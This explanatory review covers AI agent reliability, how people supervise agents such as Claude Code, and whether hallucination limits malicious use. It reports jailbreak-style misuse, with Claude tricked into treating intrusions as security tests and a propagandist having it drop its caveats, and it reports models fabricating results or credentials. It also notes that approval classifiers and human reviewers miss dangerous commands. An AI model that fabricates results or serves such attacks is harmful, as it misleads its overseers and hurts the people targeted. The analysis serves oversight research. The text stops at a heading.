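A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall when it doesn't. An agent might have a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. If half the tasks are easy, it completes 70% of one-hour tasks and 53% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to drop from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second, although it is constant within every task.

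*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't rule out this explanation, and uses repeated attempts at the same tasks to investigate further. If the failure rate within each task is constant, an agent is exactly as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The imaginary agent does each 53% of the time. If the failure rate rises during a task, succeeding at both short attempts is more likely than succeeding at the long one, and if it falls, less likely.

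Zhao found no clear evidence that any model's failure rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate seemed to rise. In the newer data, it also seemed to rise for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, for example that tasks of different lengths vary equally in difficulty.

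A rising failure rate could mean that early mistakes cause later ones, or that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to find out which. If early mistakes do cause later ones, a review halfway through could prevent many of the later mistakes.

Differences between tasks also affect the 80% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which allowing for these differences changed the horizon by about a factor of ten. In another analysis, by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. This suggests that agents tend to fail repeatedly on particular tasks. A company with good records could learn which tasks those are, even if the agent can't identify them.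 But rerunning a task would be a weak substitute for review, because the agent would often fail again.

### Measures of reliability

A time horizon is an average, so it doesn't show whether a user can predict the failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) measured predictability and other aspects of reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the corrected part of τ-bench has 26 customer-service tasks such as changing bookings and issuing refunds.

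The team used twelve metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For one of them, outcome consistency, each agent attempted every task five times. With p as the share of attempts that succeeded, the score for a task is:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, although accuracy rose considerably.

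Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. This uneven progress affects how much work can run without review. In the example with 100 tasks, an overconfident agent that gave every task a 95% chance of success would lead the company to skip every review, at a cost of $400. A perfectly calibrated agent that gave every task 80% would lead it to review everything, for $200. To cut the cost to $100, the company would need an agent that could tell which tasks were doubtful.

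Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. They recommend requiring more reliability from agents with more autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

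### Evidence from real research

METR can score all of its tasks automatically, but most work can't be scored that way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers hand to coding agents. Between January and July 2026, the agents generally became more successful at easier and harder tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help.

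These figures are only a rough guide to how much work could run unsupervised. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded the unclear cases. A researcher may interrupt an agent that is doing well because she has changed her mind about what she wants. She may also let an agent work alone and then check the result carefully.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested longer projects that are much harder to score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to produce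 its own paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened to repair a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tested a few possible signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

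A separate AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over many rounds and never recommended acceptance. It was more lenient than the human experts but raised many of the same objections. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither agent tried a fundamentally different approach. The 100-step calculation assumes that an agent repairs the errors it notices, but these agents mostly didn't.

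The agents were better at catching specific mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper working for the main agent, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had been told to check this work, and it caught all five. A false result is easier to correct than a badly chosen experiment, which may explain why agents can do long engineering jobs and still produce poor research.

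Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but the researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. For now, the study is good evidence that an agent that succeeds at engineering tasks can't necessarily run a whole research project alone.

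### When stepping in would help

The rule at the start assumes that a review catches every error. The company then only needs to know how likely an error is and what it would cost. In reality, a person may not be able to fix the problem. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, therefore separate the chance that an agent will fail from the benefit of stepping in:

benefit of stepping in = expected result with help − expected result without help

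Suppose two agents are moving customer records to a new database, and each has an 80% chance of failing. One needs a password that a colleague could supply in a minute. The other has already overwritten the only copy of the records. Someone should help the first agent and stop the second, but an alarm that measures only the risk of failure would treat them the same. Better calibration wouldn't solve this, because 80% is the correct figure for both.

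Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in simulated household tasks with small models. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, the best action was to hand the task to an expert in 46% of cases and to give up in 48%.

For finished work, the same point means that a company should skip a review when the chance of an error, times the loss, times the chance that the review would prevent that loss, is less than the cost of the review. If reviewers in the first example caught only half the errors, reviewing all 100 tasks would cost $200 and still let through $200 of losses, the same $400 total the company would lose without any review.

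## Do people supervise less as models become more reliable?

A company that weighed the cost of each review against the expected loss from errors would rightly review less as errors became rarer. The premise about delegation, however, concerns what people actually do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Someone may distrust an agent and still let it run unsupervised, so surveys of trust can't show whether people supervise less.

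### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reliance. It covers millions of interactions, many of them in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on full auto-approval. New users did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did it in over 40%.

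Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Claude also stopped by itself to ask for clarification. In its list of main findings, Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks Claude did so more than twice as often as people interrupted it. In the body of the article, Anthropic instead reports that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

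Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Only 32% supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more input. Most importantly, users only interrupt for problems they notice. Anthropic would need to count the errors users missed to tell whether supervision had become worse or just more selective.

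People also choose whether to keep using the product, which weakens the comparison between new and experienced users. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 always auto-approve and 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using Claude Code and everyone else stays, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anybody changing their habits. The study included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keen on auto-approval from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

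#### The longest turns

The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns also rose, from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases. If model quality alone determined it, it should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model and stayed flat in between. Anthropic suggests that regular users were building trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

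The smooth rise doesn't rule out an effect of model quality. Users may take weeks to discover that a new model is better, so a sudden improvement could produce a gradual rise. People can also come to trust a model that hasn't changed, because someone who has seen it succeed fifty times has more reason to leave it unsupervised than someone who has seen it succeed twice. People would then delegate more because the model is reliable, even though its error rate hasn't fallen.

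The trend partly reversed after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within about a month and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The trend also involves very few turns, and the median turn lasted around 45 seconds throughout.

#### Reliability and intervention

Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closest to testing whether people supervise less as models become more reliable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fall is consistent with people supervising less, but an agent that fails less also gives them fewer reasons to step in, so interventions would probably have fallen even if everybody had watched as closely as before.

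Another of Anthropic's results suggests that reliability isn't the main influence on supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on its models, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Agents generally fail more often on complex tasks, so if people matched their supervision to reliability, they would be involved more often in those tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It used Claude to classify the calls and regards both figures as upper bounds.

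Long unsupervised runs also seem to be unusual outside coding. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Approval by habit

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

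A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans much more carefully than prompts.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 943.

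These results favour a product that Anthropic sells. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The drop from 17% to 5% still indirectly supports the premise, because a more reliable agent would also produce longer runs of harmless prompts. But boredom or tiredness could explain the drop equally well, and the experiment didn't compare agents with different error rates.

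### Why rare errors are harder to catch

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, the person supervising it loses the practice needed to take over when it fails. Later studies found that people can become complacent and monitor a machine less when it is reliable, and that more automation can leave them less able to understand what the machine is doing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) connects this research to AI agents. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed and cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

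People also become worse at detecting a signal as it gets rarer and as they spend longer watching for it, a well-documented pattern that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) takes as its starting point. Lapses of attention are one cause, but rarity also affects attentive reviewers. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, she flags 90 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so two-thirds of her flags are correct. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, she flags about 55 right outputs for every wrong one. As she learns that most of her flags are mistaken, she starts to demand stronger evidence before flagging an output, and so misses more of the few remaining errors.

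Those errors may also be harder to see, because developers and automated tests tend to remove the obvious ones first. Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people catch errors of this kind. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one requirement. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

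Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it. Advanced programmers caught 57% of the defects and beginners caught 17%. But people with more experience of AI agents did no better than those with less, which casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion that experienced users develop better instincts for when to step in, although the sample is small.

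A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One participant in the researchers' earlier interviews described a similar change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants caught about 40% of the silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round. The agent's code was also wrong in four of the six tasks, so the study isn't evidence of how people behave when errors are rare.

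If ordinary errors have become rare enough, complacent reviewers won't necessarily miss a greater number of them, as in the earlier example of the firm that left most of its agent's work unchecked. But they would miss more of any failures that hadn't become rarer.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

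In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and a confident wrong answer to others, chosen at random. People used it on just over half of the questions. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

| | Questions answered correctly |
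|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

The people with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% compared with 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Another experiment, with 450 people, tested whether participants would check more if they had a reason to. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. Payment and immediate feedback can therefore help people check better, but even the group that received both accepted most of the wrong answers.

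These experiments show that people may hardly check an unreliable AI, at least when nobody tells them how often it is wrong. This weakens the premise a little, since greater reliability can't remove checks that people weren't making. But the experiments don't show whether people check a more reliable AI less, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time for everybody. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, their average score would rise from about 51% to 67%.

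### Varying accuracy and stated uncertainty

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied an AI tool's reliability between people. Their 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. That chance is worth 45 cents to someone who expects the tool to succeed 90% of the time, and 25 cents to someone who expects it to succeed half the time.

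| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People were willing to pay more for the more reliable tool, as the premise predicts. But their bids rose by only 6 cents when the tool's value rose by 20, so if anything, they underused the best version. Some may have bid low because they had to write the tool's instructions and doubted their ability to do it. Anthis and colleagues measured how much people wanted to use the tool, not how carefully they checked its work, and someone could use it more while still inspecting every diagram.

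They also cite earlier research on algorithm aversion, in which people abandon a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes and judge it more harshly than a human adviser. If people treat agents this way, a few visible errors could delay delegation for a long time. But other studies have found that people prefer an algorithm to human judgement.

#### Does stated uncertainty make people check?

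Expressions of uncertainty in a model's answers can help people decide what to check only if people act on them, and whether they do seems to depend on the wording. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". The more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

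Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on the individual words the model had been unsure of. Participants could search the web and follow links before answering.

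Shading the words made people agree with the model more. Showing scores for each step made them check outside sources less, perhaps because the scores themselves felt like a check. None of the three displays reliably improved people's accuracy, but the model was often overconfident, and better confidence estimates might have helped more.

*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing people how certain an AI was helped them follow its good advice and reject its bad advice. Showing the AI's past performance, however, seemed to make people rely on it more even when it was wrong. This supports the premise that people supervise less as models become more reliable, because a more reliable system would have a good track record.

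Even reviewers who check only a model's low-confidence answers may copy its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose by only 5 points, which could be due to chance. People who saw the AI's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Reviewers may therefore do better if they form their own view of a doubtful case before they see the AI's answer.

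### Other reasons for delegating

People may also delegate for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as convenience, speed and cost. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that frequent approval requests prevent users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. A company whose reviewers become more expensive also has a reason to review less, even if the agent has not improved.

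Competition adds to this pressure. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed worried about falling behind others who were using AI tools. Another admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, though, a 30-second limit didn't make people more likely to follow wrong advice (72% followed it with the limit, compared with 75% without). Time pressure may therefore reduce checking less than people think.

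Product design can also change supervision for many people at once. By August 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, so many users now delegate approvals without having decided to. Cursor, another maker of coding tools, has a similar mode that interrupts users in only about 7% of chats. In both products, an automated reviewer replaces some human checks, so people can delegate more even if the agent makes as many errors as before. Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts, but notes that Anthropic's classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

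None of these studies shows that lower hallucination causes people to supervise less. Anthis and colleagues come closest, but they varied errors in diagrams rather than invented facts, found a small effect and didn't measure checking. Reliability probably still contributes, because people use a tool more when they see fewer errors, and some say they stop checking after repeated success. OpenAI's warning that people would trust models too much as they became more truthful is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by randomly giving people versions of the same agent that differ only in how often they invent facts. They would add the same few serious errors to each version's work and compare how many people catch them.

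## Has hallucination held back harmful use?

Criminals and spies also have to decide how closely to check an AI's work. If they now employ skilled people to catch invented results, they would need fewer of them with a more reliable model. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer systems, and concluded that the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. It had tricked Claude into treating the attacks as legitimate security tests.

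Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In an announcement published alongside the report, Anthropic adds that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials (such as passwords) that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

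The campaign still succeeded against some of its targets, so hallucination made more work for the operators but didn't stop them. Anthropic doesn't say what share of the human effort went into checking. If it was half, a model that never made things up would let the same staff run twice as many campaigns. If it was a tenth, they could run only about 11% more.

The human decisions Anthropic lists suggest that people weren't involved only to check the model's output. Operators decided whether to move from scouting targets to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. A spy agency might want a person to make those decisions even if the model never invented anything, because a bungled break-in can cause a diplomatic crisis.

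### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outside researchers have questioned how much Claude did alone. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that Dan Tentler, the cofounder of a security company, wanted to see logs and doubted the 80–90% figure. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. His accusation concerns Anthropic's motives and doesn't help settle how much of the work Claude did.

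Three academics gave more specific views in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Mike Wilkes thought the attacks were trivial but found it significant that an AI had largely coordinated them. Seun Ajao found many of the details plausible, including the need to correct hallucinated findings, but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's autonomy. Katerina Mitrokotsa called the operation a hybrid and doubted the 90% figure, partly because somebody had to correct the hallucinated credentials by hand.

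If Mitrokotsa is right, hallucination held the attackers back more than Anthropic's figures suggest, because some of the extra human work would have been correcting Claude's errors. Doubting the campaign's autonomy is therefore a reason to worry more about how much a more reliable model would help the next group of attackers.

Murray also suggests that hallucination may explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. That is possible, but the targets included large companies and government agencies that presumably had good defences, and Anthropic was banning the group's accounts while it investigated. He writes that Claude "frequently lied" to the attackers, which is a little stronger than Anthropic's description of frequent overstatement and occasional fabrication.

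### Has the obstacle weakened?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its case studies of cyberattacks, propaganda and biology do not measure how often Claude made things up, but they describe how attackers work now, which is enough for a reasonable guess about whether hallucination has held them back.

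In most of the cyber operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just giving advice. Anthropic found that the methods of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One French-speaking hacktivist, working alone, tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. That is a much higher success rate than a handful out of 30, but the comparison is weak because the targets were different, many of them political parties, media and think-tanks. In another case, agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

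Several attackers had built checks into their systems:

- A Russian-speaking criminal had his agents' findings re-tested for working access before they went into a report.
- A Chinese-speaking group told its agents to require evidence, and tried out its attacks on its own copies of the products it was studying.
- The hacktivist used some agents to vet the findings of different AI models.

A system like this can tolerate a model that makes things up, because a false finding fails the test and goes no further. It also needs less human skill. Anthropic reports that operators who let an AI run an intrusion often don't understand the victim's systems. Although they couldn't have spotted an invented result by reading it, they apparently didn't need to.

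Hallucination is therefore probably less of an obstacle to attackers than it was, perhaps because they found a way around it. Newer Claude models may also fabricate less, and they are certainly more capable, so the case studies can't separate the three explanations. People still choose the targets, decide how to make money from what they steal, and review results.

The evidence is also selective. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and an amateur who gave up because the model kept inventing passwords is unlikely to be among them. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are a broader sample. Anthropic concluded from them that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. This fits the idea that a good system around the model can make up for some of the model's faults.

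Anthropic could measure fabrication directly, because it presumably has records of both what Claude claimed and what happened next. It could calculate how often credentials failed on first use after Claude had reported that they worked, and compare that rate across models. If the rate had fallen and operators were stepping in less, that would be much better evidence than anything published so far.

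### How quickly an error shows

Hallucination hinders an operator more in some fields than in others, and much of the difference comes from how soon mistakes become apparent. In a hypothetical ten-step job where failed steps can be retried, a worker who sees each mistake immediately repeats only that step, but one who sees mistakes only at the end has to start the whole job again. The table shows the average number of steps it takes to finish.

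| | 10% of steps go wrong | 1% of steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes show immediately | 11.1 | 10.1 |
| Mistakes show only at the end | 28.7 | 11.1 |

Cutting errors by 90% saves 9% of the work when mistakes show immediately and 61% when they show only at the end. The second figure is, if anything, too low. It is based on each new attempt having an independent chance of success, but somebody who follows the same wrong instructions again will fail again.

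#### Computer intrusion

A made-up password fails as soon as someone tries it. An agent that reports 100 passwords, 30 of them real, can try them all and end up with the same 30 as an agent that invented none. A model that can test its guesses this way loses little except time by not knowing which are right.

Failed attempts can alert the defenders, though, which is why Barkan and colleagues thought self-knowledge would help attackers. If each failure has a 1% chance of setting off an alarm, 70 failures have a 51% chance. A model that recognised most of its bad passwords and tried only ten of them would reduce this to 10%. Better discrimination would therefore help an attacker who wants to stay hidden for months a lot, but would make very little difference to one who expects to finish within a day.

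Even in an intrusion, some errors are found late. In the 2025 campaign, Claude also sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence analysts. If it labels a public document as a secret, no error message appears, and the mistake goes unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads the file.

#### Laboratory biology

In a laboratory, a wrong instruction may go unnoticed until a culture dies a week later, with no sign of which step caused it. We would therefore expect hallucination to hold back a novice far more in laboratory work than in computer intrusion.

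The best evidence on novices is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 people to use either language models or only the internet on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic material. In the model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have helped considerably or hindered slightly.

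The trial wasn't designed to test whether hallucination kept these novices from succeeding. They may have received good advice but lacked the manual skill to follow it. A future trial could add a group whose AI advice an expert had corrected. If that group did no better than the novices with uncorrected advice, false advice wasn't the problem.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, so its models are more than a year old. Current models give fewer false answers to hard questions and might help novices more. But they might still be least reliable on the practical laboratory knowledge that novices need. Much of that knowledge is obscure, and Fan and colleagues found that models tend to give false answers about real but obscure subjects.

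Experts are in a different position because they can often spot a bad suggestion before acting on it. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on a dangerous virus, exchanging thousands of messages with two of its weakest models. One was Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had among the worst results in HalluHard. The researcher evidently found it useful anyway, though Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. What limited that help was Anthropic's safety filter, which blocked such work on the stronger models. (Anthropic doesn't claim that this researcher intended any harm.)

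#### Persuasion

A false claim can persuade people as well as a true one if nobody checks it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and measured how much their opinions changed. They also assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use certain strategies made it up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models less accurate.

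This shows that a model can become less accurate and more persuasive at the same time, so hallucination did little to limit persuasion. It doesn't follow that falsehoods persuade better than facts. The most persuasive models packed their answers with information, and a model that has to produce many claims quickly may run out of true ones. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

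Propagandists may even find it a nuisance when a model says it is uncertain. In an operation that Anthropic linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Another operator, in Bangladesh, used Claude to write at least 300 false news stories and noted that "no one knows the news is fake". Neither operator would have gained much from a model that hallucinated less.

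Most of these propaganda campaigns lacked an audience. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of them. The campaigns that could use state radio and television reached the most people.

### Who would gain most from a more reliable model?

Even with immediate feedback, an error can ruin an operation, as when an intruder sets off an alarm. Anthropic describes a similar risk in an operation against Iranians, in which Claude imitated a real activist and chatted with his contacts. If a friend had asked how the activist's mother was and Claude had invented an illness, the friend might have realised at once that something was wrong, and the operator couldn't have taken the message back.

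The effect of hallucination also depends on whether the operator can check the model's work. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to recruit informants in Syria. Claude wrote the messages and translated the replies, so the operator had no way to notice a mistranslation. The operator had Claude review the messages as if it were an Arabic-speaking expert, but this was a poor substitute for a real expert, given how overconfident AI reviewers were in the coding experiments. A model that could flag doubtful translations would have helped the operator.

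Large-scale fraud is at the other extreme. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. If one personality contradicts itself about where it grew up, the company loses one customer out of thousands. The company hired about one person for every three AI personalities, but mainly for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, so fewer hallucinations wouldn't have let it dismiss any of them.

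Less hallucination would therefore help malicious operators most in long laboratory projects run by novices, in intrusions that have to stay secret, and in deceiving particular people whose language or circumstances the operator doesn't know. It would make little difference to mass fraud, propaganda or quick data theft. Cases of fraud and propaganda show fairly directly that operators can tolerate errors, but the gain for novices in a laboratory is still mostly inferred from how long their mistakes take to show.

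## Do dangerous-capability evaluations measure hallucination and calibration?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. AI companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. The tests mostly measure whether the model reaches a goal, and seldom whether it can detect that it has succeeded. Someone who wanted to use the model for harm without checking its work would often need it to do both.

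Many hacking tests resemble the game capture the flag. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system with a security flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to get the string. A program then checks whether the model found the right string. The model could report break-ins that never happened along the way and still get full marks.

Testers usually give a model several attempts. They can publish its average success rate, or they can count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, a score called pass@k for k attempts. If the model has the same chance p of success in each independent attempt at a task:

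pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several scores of this kind. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the 262 challenges in at least one of four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a 70% chance of solving each challenge in a single attempt would also reach about 99.2%, and one with a 25% chance would reach about 68%. (OpenAI reports single-attempt scores for this test as well.)

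The security company Irregular tested the same two models on ten long hacking tasks. Astra solved nine of them at least once and Sol solved six. The gap was proportionally wider in average success rate, which was 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol.

ExploitBench scores also combine partial progress from separate attempts. The benchmark covers 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with 16 milestones for each. OpenAI gave the models five attempts at each flaw and counted every milestone that any attempt reached, so a model could get credit for a combination of milestones that no single attempt achieved.

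Giving a model several attempts makes sense in a safety test, because attackers can also try several times and a company that underestimates a model may release it with too few safeguards. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better instructions or tools might improve its performance. But a model may do much worse when there is no checker to pick out its successes.

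### AISI's simulated attack

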